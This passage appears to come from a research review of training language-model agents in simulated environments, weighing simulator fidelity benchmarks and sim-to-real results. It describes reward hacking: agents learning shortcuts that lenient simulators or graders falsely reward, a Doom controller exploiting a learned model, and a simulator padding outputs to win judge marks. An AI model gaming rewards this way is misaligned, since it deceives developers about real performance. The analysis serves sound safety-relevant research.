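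Timor and colleagues analyse a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE. If the reward contains random noise that averages zero and is independent of what the agent did, the estimated direction of improvement is still correct on average. The noise only makes the estimate less precise, and the extra variance shrinks in proportion to the number of attempts. A systematic error doesn't shrink. Let g be the true gradient (the direction of improvement), g̃ the estimate from K attempts with a biased reward, and B(θ) the expected total bias for an agent with parameters θ. The mean squared error is

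E‖g̃ − g‖² = Var(g̃⁽¹⁾)/K + ‖∇B(θ)‖²,

where Var(g̃⁽¹⁾) is the variance of an estimate from one attempt. More attempts reduce the first term and leave the second unchanged.

The shop example has the same structure. If an agent follows B with probability p and A otherwise, its real success rate is 0.7 − 0.3p and its simulated rate is 0.7 + 0.1p, so raising p lowers the real rate while raising the simulated one. Noise might hide B's small simulated advantage when there are few attempts, but the algorithm detects it reliably when there are many. A larger training run therefore makes the agent more likely to learn B, the worse choice in reality.

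Graders usually award 1 or 0, and their errors don't average zero: a false pass only adds reward, and a false failure only removes it. Even so, training can tolerate many of them if they are random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that random errors multiply the learning signal in GRPO by a factor that depends on

1 − (false-negative rate) − (false-positive rate).

Learning slows down while this number is positive and stops when it reaches zero.

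Suppose policies A and B each make 100 attempts, and A really fails 30 times and B 60 times. If the lenient simulator passes 40 of these 90 failures, and all 40 belong to B, A scores 70 and B scores 80, so training would select B. If the same 40 false passes fell at random on the 90 failures, A would receive 13.3 of them on average and B 26.7. The average scores would then be 83.3 and 66.7, and training would still select A. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports that Egashira and colleagues found something similar for systematic grading errors, where the pattern of the errors, not their total, determined whether training stalled or collapsed.

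Existing corrections for noisy graders don't solve the shop's problem. One correction estimates how often the grader wrongly rejects an answer by sending about 10 per cent of the rejections to a second model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of this research, reports that this method raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 for one type of false rejection. But the method failed when wrong labels followed the trained model's own errors, even when it was given the true error rates. Nobody had tested it on the errors that matter here, which are false passes that an agent can exploit.

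Random errors in tool responses also do more harm than random errors in grading. If one lookup in ten fails in the simulated shop, the agent learns to repeat lookups, which is right in the simulator but wastes effort in a shop where lookups always work.

### When a wrong simulator is good enough

The optimistic case is that an agent can learn to choose good actions from an inexact copy of the world. If a simulator made every customer easier to please, it might raise strategy A's success rate from 70 to 90 per cent and strategy B's from 40 to 60. Training would still select A, and the only error would be in the reported success rate, which would be 20 points too high.

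Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives this idea a precise form. A Bellman update calculates the value of a state s from the immediate reward r and the value v of the next state s′:

(T v)(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)].

The average is over the policy's actions and their results, and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. A model is value equivalent to the real environment if it gives the same update for every policy and value function in a chosen set, so it can leave out everything that doesn't affect those updates. An invented chair price would therefore be harmless if no decision or reward depends on it, which supports Tang and colleagues' argument about the weather in Seattle. Grimm argues that this principle underlies the success of several systems, including the game-playing program MuZero.

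However, the set of policies has to include those that training might reach. In the shop, the simulator is equivalent to reality for A alone but not for A and B together. Developers don't know in advance which shortcuts an agent will try, so they can't easily tell which errors are irrelevant.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, make the optimistic case for language-model agents. Their system, DreamGym, uses a language model to write both the next state and the reward, and they also report training experiments with it. They argue that training needs varied, informative and causally consistent interactions more than perfect realism, and they support this with a theorem. If training in simulation changes the policy from π to π′, the real improvement satisfies

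J(π′) − J(π) ≥ G − 4γV_max δ/(1 − γ)² − 2[ε_R/(1 − γ) + 2γR_max ε_P/(1 − γ)²].

G is the estimated gain in simulation, and δ limits how far the policy may change in any state. ε_R is the simulator's largest error in the reward, and ε_P is its largest error in the next state. R_max is the largest reward for one step, and V_max = R_max/(1 − γ). The agent is certain to improve if the gain exceeds both penalties.

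The theorem is valid but rests on strong assumptions. ε_R and ε_P are maximum errors over every possible state and action, including the early exchange that no recording contains. Chen and colleagues write that both can be very small, but they don't measure them in the analysis. The bound δ has to hold in every state, but the training algorithms they use penalise large changes without ruling them out.

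With γ = 0.97, R_max = 1, perfect rewards and a next-state error of 0.02, the model-error penalty is about 86. DreamGym gives a reward of 1 for completing a task and nothing otherwise, so the real improvement cannot exceed 1. The largest next-state error would have to be under about 0.00023 for the penalty to fall below 1.

The theorem mainly shows which quantities would need to be small for a guarantee. It doesn't really show that realism is unnecessary either, because ε_P is a total variation distance, so an irrelevant difference in the text of the next state counts as much as a false order status. DreamGym reduces this problem by describing web pages as short lists of elements, which removes many irrelevant details. Value equivalence explains better than the theorem why the remaining differences might not matter.

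### An early example of exploitation

Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) showed how an agent can exploit a learned simulator. Their agent played a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained a neural network to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller to play entirely within the network's predictions.

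In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that prevented the simulated monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which was possible in the real game. The controller also had access to the network's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the sampling temperature τ, which controls how random the predictions are, and tested each trained controller in the actual game. Each figure is an average, given with its spread.

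| Temperature | Score in simulation | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller scored almost perfectly in simulation but did worse than random play in the game. The network predicts several possible futures with different probabilities, and a low temperature nearly always selects the most likely one. As a result, the simulated monsters never fired, so the controller had nothing to dodge.

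Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives a 5 per cent chance to an event and 95 per cent to its absence, the event's chance becomes about 0.3 per cent at τ = 0.5 and about 19 per cent at τ = 2. Raising the temperature made the fireballs reappear. It also made tricks that depend on one exact sequence of predictions unreliable, whereas skills such as dodging work across many sequences. At τ = 1.30, though, the simulated game became so hard that the controller learned less.

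The simulated scores fall at every step as the temperature rises, so a developer without the actual game would probably have chosen 0.10 instead of the best setting, 1.15. For a simulated shop, a higher temperature helps only if the model already assigns a higher probability to a refusal when the order is undelivered. Otherwise it adds refusals at random, which penalise agents whether or not they checked the order's status.

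### Domain randomisation

A related remedy is to vary the simulated world from one episode to the next. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a robot's vision model on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The model then located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. They argue that with enough variation in training, the real world may look to the model like another variation.

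For an agent, this means maximising the average reward over many simulated environments instead of the reward in one. Suppose the delivery rule applies in a fraction q of the simulated shops and the rest are lenient. A still succeeds 70 per cent of the time. B's average success rate is 0.4q + 0.8(1 − q), or 0.8 − 0.4q, so A does better once q exceeds 0.25. The developer needs to have thought of the rule and given it enough weight, but doesn't need to know whether the real shop enforces it.

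In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen and Hu (2021) model the simulator as a set of environments with adjustable parameters. They prove that transfer can succeed under mild conditions without any real training data, and they stress that the agent needs memory. In a simulated online shop, for example, an agent with memory can use an error message to work out which kind of shop it is in and adapt during the episode, while an agent without memory has to use one compromise strategy for every shop.

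Too much variation is also a problem. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), the guarantee for choosing uniformly among N candidate simulators worsens roughly as N³ log N, partly because uniform choice ignores any data from the real system. The paper studies an alternative that first fits the distribution to recorded data, so that training concentrates on plausible environments. But if the recordings contain no refused exchange, the developer can't use them to determine how often to include the rule.

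Ahmed and Khalil apply the principle to a language-model simulator used to test agents rather than train them. They keep every fact their human workers observed and, before each trial, draw the unknown ones, such as other shops' stock, from plausible ranges. They give the simulator the drawn values as fixed facts, so these values can vary between trials but not within one.

They also found that they couldn't rely on the language model to vary the simulated workers' mistakes. When the model generated them, all nine were late reports or detours of a few minutes. A separate program now draws the mistakes at close to the rates seen in the real trial, and the model only acts them out. The same method could make a simulated customer withhold an order number, or a simulated tool fail, as often as real ones do.

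## How closely simulated responses match real ones

In 2023, Ruan and colleagues presented ToolEmu, an emulator for exposing risky behaviour in agents. A risk found in an emulator matters only if the agent would behave the same way with the real tool, so the method's value depends on how closely the emulated responses match real ones.

Later studies give a simulator an action whose correct result the researchers already know, then compare its response with that result. Their figures vary widely. *SynthTools* reports 94 per cent agreement with tools that run as program code. On AgentWorldBench, the Qwen Team's test, the best simulator scored 58.71 out of 100. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested seven general-purpose models, the best of which correctly predicted the environment's new state in 42.3 per cent of cases. Chuang and colleagues found invented tool content in only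 1.33 per cent of conversations.

| Study | Sample | Reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthTools* | 161 calls to 20 tools | Output of the tools' code | 94% of calls matched |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | 2,170 steps from recorded tasks | Recorded output of the real environment | 58.71 out of 100 |
| Liu and colleagues | 400 calls in 167 environments | State after running the code | 42.3% of states correct |
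| Chuang and colleagues | 51 scenarios, ten attempts each | Facts in the written scenario | 1.33% with invented content |

### Tools with fixed rules

*SynthTools* compared its simulator with 20 tools from ACEBench, a tool-use benchmark whose tools are ordinary code. The test used about eight calls written for each tool, some valid and others breaking the tool's rules. The simulator had the same starting records as the benchmark, so it didn't have to guess which users or bookings existed. It matched the code in 151 of 161 calls (94 per cent), and for 14 tools it matched every time.

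A simulated response could match the real one even if the wording differed. In one example, an agent upgrades a flight to business class, and both responses confirm the change and a charge of 1,800 in different words.

Most of the ten mismatches came from the order of a tool's checks. If a request lacks a login and also has a wrong parameter, the real tool may report one fault and the simulator the other. The agent might fix the wrong thing first, but it still learns that the request fails. This is much less harmful than the simulator accepting a request that the real tool refuses.

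The simulator did slightly better on the project's own generated tools, with 97 per cent of 698 responses correct. In 498 cases it only had to return an answer already in the records, and it did so 98 per cent of the time. People checked the other 200 responses, which covered invalid calls and valid requests for new information, and judged 94 per cent correct. These tools have no real version, so "correct" here means consistent with the tool's description.

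*SynthTools* also discards tools that are hard to simulate. A language-model judge examines eight to ten test calls per tool, and the tool stays only if the judge finds at most one mistake. This reduced the collection from 85,447 tools to 73,883. Discarding tools is sensible when building a large training set, but a developer simulating a particular shop can't leave out the difficult ones.

Errors add up over a task, however. If each simulated response has a 94 per cent chance of matching the real one, and errors are independent, all the responses in a ten-call task will match only 54 per cent of the time.

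### AgentWorldBench

AgentWorldBench tests simulators on much messier material. The Qwen Team ran five strong models as agents on tasks from nine existing benchmarks and recorded what the real environments returned. Each of the 2,170 samples is one step from these recordings. The simulator receives the true history up to that step and the agent's next action, and has to write the environment's response.

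For the text environments, the team took the first and last steps of each recording and three from the middle, then kept a random half of all samples. For phones, websites and desktop systems, it chose harder steps, because predicting the result of typing into a field is too easy. The scores for those three are therefore probably lower than they would be in ordinary use.

A language-model judge, GPT-5.2, compares each prediction with the recorded output and gives it a mark from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

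- Format: does the output have the right structure, such as valid fields or a proper command prompt?
- Factuality: are the stated facts correct, such as file contents and search results?
- Consistency: does the output agree with itself and with earlier steps?
- Realism: does it behave like the real environment, with similar style and plausible values?
- Quality: is it complete without being much longer than the real output?

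The judge requires an exact match only for some content, because a simulator cannot predict details such as the next process number a computer will assign. It sorts content into three classes. Deterministic content, such as the result of a calculation or a file that the agent wrote earlier, must match exactly. Content that existed before the task began, such as the version of an installed program, needs only the right format and a plausible value. Runtime metadata, such as times and process numbers, needs the right format and a plausible value within a valid range.

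The judging rules for terminals reasonably avoid penalising harmless differences, but their allowance for pre-existing content can hide harmful ones. Suppose a file lists the office chair's order as "processed" and the simulator shows it as "delivered". Both are plausible, so the judge should accept either, even though the agent should act differently in each case. The rules for tool calls are stricter, because a simulated success must match a real success and a simulated error must match a real error. A simulator that accepted the early exchange would lose marks for factuality and realism but could still get full marks for format.

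The Qwen Team's larger simulator had the highest average score, 58.71, followed by GPT-5.4 with 58.25. The best scores by environment were 70.20 for desktop systems, 70.10 for tool calls, 68.49 for software engineering, 61.74 for Android phones, 59.18 for terminals and 54.66 for websites. The best score for search was much lower, at 37.82.

The lead over GPT-5.4 is too small to mean much. The team also trained its simulator with a reward based on the same five dimensions, so it was optimised for this kind of scoring. On a separate set of rule-based checks, GPT-5.4 came first with 72.93 per cent, and the team's simulator came fourth with 67.12. Specialised training raised the larger model's average on the main test from 54.74 to 58.71, but its score for tool calls barely changed (68.31 to 68.24).

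Factuality was the weakest dimension. Reinforcement learning raised the smaller simulator's factuality score from 2.03 to 2.26 and its consistency score from 2.81 to 3.10. Format stopped improving much sooner than consistency, which suggests that the format of a response is easier to learn than its content.

The score of 58.71 depends on the judge, so it should not be read as the percentage of correct observations. GPT-5.2 was the strictest of the three judges tested and Gemini 3 Flash the most lenient. Their rankings of the simulators were similar, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, and all three gave the lowest marks for factuality.

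Judges of this kind can also reward wording that doesn't make a prediction more accurate. During training, the simulator learned to earn higher marks by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The team responded with rule-based rewards and exact matching for deterministic content. In a simulated shop, a simulator with this habit might tell the agent that a refused exchange had gone through.

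### Why the scores differ

The main difference is how much information the simulator needs beyond what is in its prompt. For the ACEBench tools, the supplied records and rules largely determine the answer. A simulated search engine needs the contents of the web, which keep changing and can't fit in any prompt. AgentWorldBench scores search and tool calls on the same five dimensions, and the best search score is only about half the best tool-call score, which supports this explanation.

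The accuracy of a simulated response also depends on the steps that came before it. *SynthTools* tested individual calls from a known starting point, whereas AgentWorldBench includes the last steps of long tasks. Length alone doesn't predict accuracy well, though. Simulators do better on tool calls than on terminal commands, even though tool-call samples average 59,300 tokens and terminal samples only 12,900. Much of the extra text consists of tool definitions, which make the answer easier to work out.

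Tracking the effects of earlier actions seems to be harder. The rule-based checks test this with cases such as a file that the agent writes and later reads. They also test whether an invalid action, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist, returns a suitable error.

| Environment | Simulator | Suitable error for an invalid action | Earlier changes respected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | GPT-5.4 | 84.5% | 88.0% |
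| Tool calls | Qwen Team's | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| Terminal | GPT-5.4 | 88.7% | 53.7% |
| Terminal | Qwen Team's | 77.7% | 51.2% |
| Software engineering | GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 61.9% |
| Software engineering | Qwen Team's | 62.5% | 57.1% |

These results reflect the faults that matter for training better than the overall average does. GPT-5.4 failed to return a suitable error for about one in six invalid tool calls, and the Qwen Team's simulator failed to do so for about one in four. In terminals, both simulators failed to respect an earlier change almost half the time. The checks use only steps with a clearly determined outcome, so vague or open-ended content doesn't explain the failures.

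The 94 and the 58.71 also come from different scoring methods, since one is a share of calls and the other is an average mark. A response with the right outcome but a missing detail counts as a match in the test that reports a share of calls, but loses marks in the other. A well-written but false response might get 5 for format, 1 for factuality, 5 for consistency, 3 for realism and 4 for quality, which averages 3.6 out of 5, even though it would not count as a match.

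### Correct responses with the wrong state

A simulator can return the right message and still lose track of what has happened. Liu and colleagues designed EnvSimBench to separate these two things. They define environment simulation ability as a model's capacity to predict the change of state and the feedback that an action causes, given the current state and the code that carries out the action. The model therefore has far more information than most simulators get. If s is the true state, a the tool call and code(a) the tool's program, the model predicts

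(ô, Δ̂) = f(s, a, code(a)),

where ô is the response and Δ̂ is a list of changes to the state. A program applies these changes to s and checks whether the result is identical to the state that the real code produced. It separately checks whether the response is identical, word for word.

The 400 samples come from recordings of GPT-4o-mini working in coded environments. Seven general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave these results:

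| Effect of the real call | Samples | State correct | Response identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 20 | 100% | 15–95% |
| Succeeds without changing anything | 80 | 99–100% | 65–84% |
| Makes 1 or 2 changes | 50 | 22–50% | 10–96% |
| Makes 3 to 6 changes | 200 | 8.5–17.5% | 12.5–81.5% |
| Makes 7 to 12 changes | 50 | 4–28% | 8–74% |

The models almost always predicted the state correctly when it stayed the same, but they did badly when it changed. The overall score of 42.3 per cent therefore depends heavily on the mix of samples, three-quarters of which involve a change. The best-scoring model was right in 100 per cent of the cases without a change and 64 per cent of those with a single change. If 80 per cent of an agent's calls were lookups and the rest made one change each, the same model would predict about 93 per cent of the states correctly.

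Some models did better with seven or more changes than with five because the cases they solved mostly repeat one simple change, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. The general pattern was the same in a larger test with 100 samples for each number of changes, where the models predicted 53 to 81 per cent of states correctly with one change, 22 to 39 per cent with two, and 1 to 6 per cent with five. Letting the models reason before answering made little difference on the original 400 samples, where the best overall score rose only to 43.5 per cent.

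Exact matching exaggerates the problem somewhat. For example, a tool that checks a one-time passcode has to update five fields, one of which records the current time. One model identified all five fields but gave a time that was 34 seconds off, so its prediction counted as wrong. That error would probably not affect an agent. But for the six models for which Liu and colleagues give a breakdown, values that depend on the moment of execution appear in only 23 to 28 per cent of the failed cases with three or more changes. A more common error was to leave out a new record, such as the log entry that a tool creates when someone returns equipment.

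An agent often cannot notice these mistakes. In cases with three changes and a wrong state, the response was still identical to the real one 72 per cent of the time for GPT-5.4, 82 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2, 84 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 86 per cent for GLM-5. In the shop, the simulator might correctly confirm a valid exchange but fail to reserve the new chair. The agent would see nothing wrong until a later lookup showed the chair as available to somebody else.

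The corresponding figures were much lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0 per cent) and MiniMax-M2.7 (19 per cent). Liu and colleagues suggest that these models may be safer as simulators because their errors are easier to detect, but this is doubtful because both models tend to leave out the outer structure of a response even when the state is right. Claude's state was correct for all 20 failed calls, but its response matched the real one exactly in only 15 per cent of them, so a mismatch would be a poor sign that the state is wrong.

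This evidence covers the errors that start state drift, but not drift itself. Each prediction began from the true state, so a mistake in one sample could not affect another. In an ordinary simulation, the next response would build on the mistake.

### Missing information and ignored information

All seven models left the state unchanged after a failed call, so other simulators may be lenient more because they lack information than because they can't apply rules. In EnvSimBench, the delivery rule would be visible in the code and the order's status in the state. AgentWorldBench gives the simulator neither the tool's code nor the complete state, and GPT-5.4 missed about one error in six there. This comparison is weak evidence at best, because the tests differ in other ways and EnvSimBench has only 20 failed calls. A simulator can also get the state right but the message wrong. For one failed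 call, Claude left the state unchanged but reported that it had scheduled a workout successfully.

Chuang and colleagues got their rate of 1.33 per cent from GPT-5 with complete scenarios, and the rate rose steadily as they removed facts. Their experiment varied one cause at a time, so it is stronger and more direct evidence for the explanation than a comparison between benchmarks.

The low hallucination rate includes only tool responses that a language-model judge finds supported by neither the scenario nor the agent's request. The judge does not compare them with responses from a real payment system. If a scenario omitted the delivery rule, the simulator could accept the early exchange without contradicting the scenario, and the judge would have no basis for counting that response as hallucinated.

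Giving the model the facts doesn't ensure that it uses them. In EnvSimBench, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to mark a task as completed because it was "already completed", although the state in its prompt showed the task as in progress. In another case, a tool call submitted three valid wildlife observations, and four models rejected all of them. Three objected to valid latitudes, such as 38.75. The fourth said the observations were duplicates made within one minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart.

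Simulators can be too strict as well as too lenient. If one refuses requests that the real system would accept, an agent may learn to avoid them.

Training data can also make a simulator lenient. Liu and colleagues trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model only on calls that changed the state. It predicted 47.5 per cent of all states correctly, better than any of the seven general-purpose models. But for calls that failed or changed nothing, it never produced the right response, and it wrote success messages instead of errors. A version trained on a more balanced mixture got 78 per cent of these responses right and still predicted 45.3 per cent of states correctly. This supports the earlier concern about the failed attempts missing from *WebWorld*.

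### Actions outside the test

None of these tests uses actions from an agent trained in the simulator being tested. AgentWorldBench uses steps by strong agents, which seldom make crude mistakes, and EnvSimBench uses steps by GPT-4o-mini. A simulator may correctly predict the responses to all of these steps and still reward an agent like B in the earlier example, which requests exchanges without looking up the order.

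The recordings can lack whole types of failure. AgentWorldBench has no rule-based check of errors in search, because nearly all the recorded searches succeeded. Its results therefore don't show how a simulated search engine would respond to the malformed or pointless queries an agent makes early in training.

Averages also hide rare but exploitable errors. If a simulator scored 0 instead of 60 on 1 per cent of the steps in AgentWorldBench, its average would fall by only 0.6 points, about the same as the gap between the two best simulators.

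Each sample in the Qwen Team's benchmark gives the simulator the true history up to that step. When it is used to train an agent, the simulator has to continue from its own earlier responses, including the false ones. The team samples the first step of every text recording partly because errors there carry forward, but the benchmark scores each step separately, so it doesn't measure how far those errors spread.

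A developer with an executable copy of the environment could run the trained agent's new actions in it and compare the results with the simulator's. Without such a copy, a developer can partly check the simulator with deliberately invalid calls like those in *SynthTools*, but these only test its responses to mistakes that the developer thinks of in advance.

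## Training experiments with simulated tools, search and websites

In a training experiment, the developer trains an agent in simulation and then measures how often it succeeds in the real environment, so habits that work only in the simulator don't raise its score. Agents improved in nearly all the experiments below, but it is harder to say why, because simulated training usually also changes the tasks, the rewards or the examples that the agent imitates.

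### Simulated search against Google

*ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) offers one of the closest comparisons between training with real and simulated tools. It used reinforcement learning to train agents to answer factual questions. An agent could search several times before answering, and its reward depended on how many words its answer shared with the correct one. Some agents trained with Google, while others trained with a language model that wrote five short documents in reply to each query. In the final test, every agent used Google to answer questions from seven collections, and an answer counted only if it exactly matched a correct one.

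The agent in the most detailed comparison was Qwen-2.5-3B, which averaged 8.82 per cent before training and 32.81 per cent after training with Google. Training with simulated search gave these averages:

| Size of the simulator | Prompted only | Fine-tuned on real search results |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 29.44% | 30.47% |
| 7 billion | 31.39% | 33.53% |
| 14 billion | 31.50% | 34.47% |

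The fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter simulator also beat Google with the five other agents tested. Its lead across all six ranged from 0.5 to 3.6 points.

A simulator may beat the real search engine because the developer can control the quality of its results. Sun and colleagues could make the simulator write useful or useless documents by changing a word in its prompt. They raised the probability of useless documents during training according to

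p(i) = p_s + (p_e − p_s) · (b^(i/m) − 1)/(b − 1),

where i is the current training step, m is the total number of steps, and p_s and p_e are the starting and final probabilities. With b = 4, the probability covers only a third of the distance in the first half of training, so the agent learns the basics before most of the bad results arrive.

This schedule accounts for much of the lead over training with Google. When Sun and colleagues fixed the probability at 0.5 throughout, the Qwen agent's average fell from 34.47 to 32.59 per cent, slightly below the result with Google. The average for a Llama agent of similar size fell from 36.07 to 34.84 per cent, still above the 34.21 per cent with Google. A developer could try the same schedule with real search by mixing irrelevant pages into the results.

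As with GTM, the simulator's prompt also contained the question and its correct answer. Tang and colleagues cite this experiment to support their view that a simulator does not need to reproduce the real world. The experiment supports that view for the wording of search results, but the simulator was given the correct answer, the one fact that determined the reward. The method therefore suits developers who already have many questions with known answers.

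### Learning from simulated recordings

In supervised fine-tuning, the agent never interacts with the simulator. Li and colleagues compared models trained on their seed recordings with models trained on the much larger simulated collections that GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote from those seeds. The τ²-Bench results cover its airline and retail tasks, and the AgentBench results cover command-line and web tasks.

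| Agent and test | Seeds → simulated recordings | Untrained | Trained on seeds | Trained on simulated recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, τ²-Bench | 5,000 → 90,000 | 23.8 | 35.7 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, τ²-Bench | 5,000 → 90,000 | 14.7 | 30.4 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OfficeBench | 76 → 30,000 | 19.2 | 25.9 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AgentBench | 668 → 15,000 | 32.8 | 40.6 | 42.6 |

The τ²-Bench score of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, rose from 36.9 to 58.9, above GPT-4o's 54.2 but below the 63.2 of o4-mini, which generated some of the recordings.

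Part of the advantage comes from the larger number of simulated recordings. With equal numbers, simulated recordings worked about as well as the seeds on OfficeBench and AgentBench, and better on τ²-Bench. But GPT-5 and o4-mini had also written the agent's turns in the simulated recordings, so the smaller models were imitating stronger agents. The gain may come mostly from these good examples of what to do, and little from the simulated tool responses. A developer could test this by having the same strong models write the agent's turns but running their tool calls in the benchmark's actual code.

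Xiao and colleagues used their WebWorld simulator to generate 8,000 recordings for training web agents. They started with a concrete task, such as booking a flight to London on a certain date, and had a model reduce it to a vague goal. An agent pursued this goal in the simulated web, and a model then wrote a new concrete task to fit what the agent had done. The agent attempted the new task, and only successful attempts went into the training data.

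Fine-tuning on these recordings raised Qwen3-8B's score from 9.8 to 20.7 per cent and Qwen3-14B's from 15.1 to 24.3 per cent on WebArena, which consists of working websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. On MiniWoB++, a set of short browser tasks, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.4 to 59.3 per cent and Qwen3-14B from 54.9 to 63.2 per cent. The gains were uneven, with Qwen3-8B rising from 5.0 to 23.3 per cent on the forum tasks but slipping from 18.2 to 17.5 per cent on a mixed group of other tasks.

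The baseline was the untrained model, so these results don't show how simulated recordings compare with the same number of real ones. Xiao and colleagues admit that their simulator tends to produce outcomes that are too favorable to the agent's action. In the last step of their method, a false success in the simulator can therefore enter the collection as an example to imitate. The gains on WebArena are still real because it tests agents on working websites, but a stricter simulator might have produced larger gains.

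### Practising in simulation

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, then trained it with reinforcement learning on OfficeBench tasks that involve one application. They tested it on tasks that involve two or three.

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Then practice in the real software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Then practice with o4-mini as simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

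Training with the simulator gave the larger gain, and Li and colleagues suggest a reason based on one example. OfficeBench returns short, fixed error messages, whereas the simulator explained the problem, such as an appointment overlapping with a lunch break, so the agent could correct its plan. Training with a simulator that differs from the real system can therefore work better than training on the real system. The agent kept its advantage when tested with the short messages. But o4-mini also awarded the rewards in the simulated runs, so the explanations may not be the only cause.

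On τ²-Bench, simulated practice added less to what fine-tuning had achieved. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 40.1 to 42.8 and Qwen3-8B from 49.3 to 51.0.

Chen and colleagues made a broader comparison with their system, DreamGym. They trained three agents on WebShop (an artificial online shop), ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebArena-Lite, with a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B writing the observations and rewards. The table gives success rates in the actual benchmarks after training with GRPO.

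| Test | Agent | 80,000 real steps | Simulation only | Simulation, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 62.1% | 59.3% | 70.5% |
| WebShop | Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 63.9% | 75.0% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1% | 68.3% | 72.1% |
| ALFWorld | Llama-3.2-3B | 65.3% | 62.1% | 65.0% |
| ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.9% | 66.3% | 75.9% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 79.8% | 71.0% | 82.4% |
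| WebArena-Lite | Llama-3.2-3B | 7.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| WebArena-Lite | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.7% |
| WebArena-Lite | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.1% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

Chen and colleagues say that training only in simulation performs on par with real training on WebShop and ALFWorld. Their results support this for WebShop, but less so for ALFWorld. They repeated the experiment with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, and the simulation-only agents scored 2.1 to 8.8 points lower in all six ALFWorld comparisons across the two algorithms.

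Combining simulated and real training worked better. Agents that trained in simulation and then took 5,000 real steps beat those with 80,000 real steps in nine of the 12 comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld. This is probably the study's most useful result for developers with limited access to a real system.

WebArena-Lite is slow and hard to reset, so it is poorly suited to reinforcement learning. Agents trained in the real environment succeeded on 4.8 to 7.3 per cent of its tasks, while those trained only in simulation succeeded on 9.1 to 14.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues write of success rates above 30 per cent, but no WebArena figure in their table is close to that, so they may mean the relative improvement.

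Simulation-only training still used some real data. The simulator had learned from recordings of real environments, and it retrieved similar past experiences while it ran. With 10,000 recorded steps, it could train a WebShop agent to a success rate above 50 per cent. For WebArena, such recordings are available from the benchmark's public leaderboard. A simulator trained on them may reproduce details of the same websites the agent is later tested on, an advantage that a developer with a new system wouldn't have.

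More varied training tasks also improved results. DreamGym writes harder versions of tasks that the agent completes only some of the time. Without these new tasks, the agent's success rate fell from 63.9 to 57.3 per cent on WebShop and from 13.3 to 7.3 per cent on WebArena. Removing the simulator's step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect, lowering the rates to 55.8 and 7.3 per cent.

### Trained simulators and detailed instructions

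The experiments in *Qwen-AgentWorld* vary the simulator. One set concerns OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform for everyday digital work such as sorting email, scheduling and managing files. The Qwen Team started with a small number of real recordings and extracted each one's user request and initial state, including installed applications, files and account settings. It then varied the states and rewrote or combined the requests to generate 4,000 simulated environments. The reward was based on a list of expected results for each task.

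The agent was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with up to 50 turns per task.

| Simulator used in training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, the larger version | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The general model gave almost no benefit, while the specialised one improved the scores by 4.3 and 7.1 points. The specialised simulator's training environments did not include OpenClaw, so the result suggests that a trained simulator can be useful for unfamiliar software. It doesn't prove that the specialised training caused the improvement, because the two simulators are built on different models. A stricter control would use Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the general model that was trained to make the specialised simulator.

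In another set of experiments, the agent used many kinds of software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *Qwen-AgentWorld* compares simulation with and without detailed control instructions. To prepare the instructions, the team had strong agents such as Claude Opus 4.6 solve tasks in real MCP environments and kept the recordings that passed automatic verification. The team turned each recording into a simulator prompt containing an initial state, a summary of hidden facts such as database contents and permissions, and instructions on how to respond at each turn. These could tell the simulator to return an error at a certain point, withhold an intermediate result or make part of a batch operation fail. They also specified the final state that counts as success.

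The tests were Tool Decathlon, which covers 32 applications, and MCPMark, which has 127 tasks.

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond fine-tuning | 32.4% | 21.5% |
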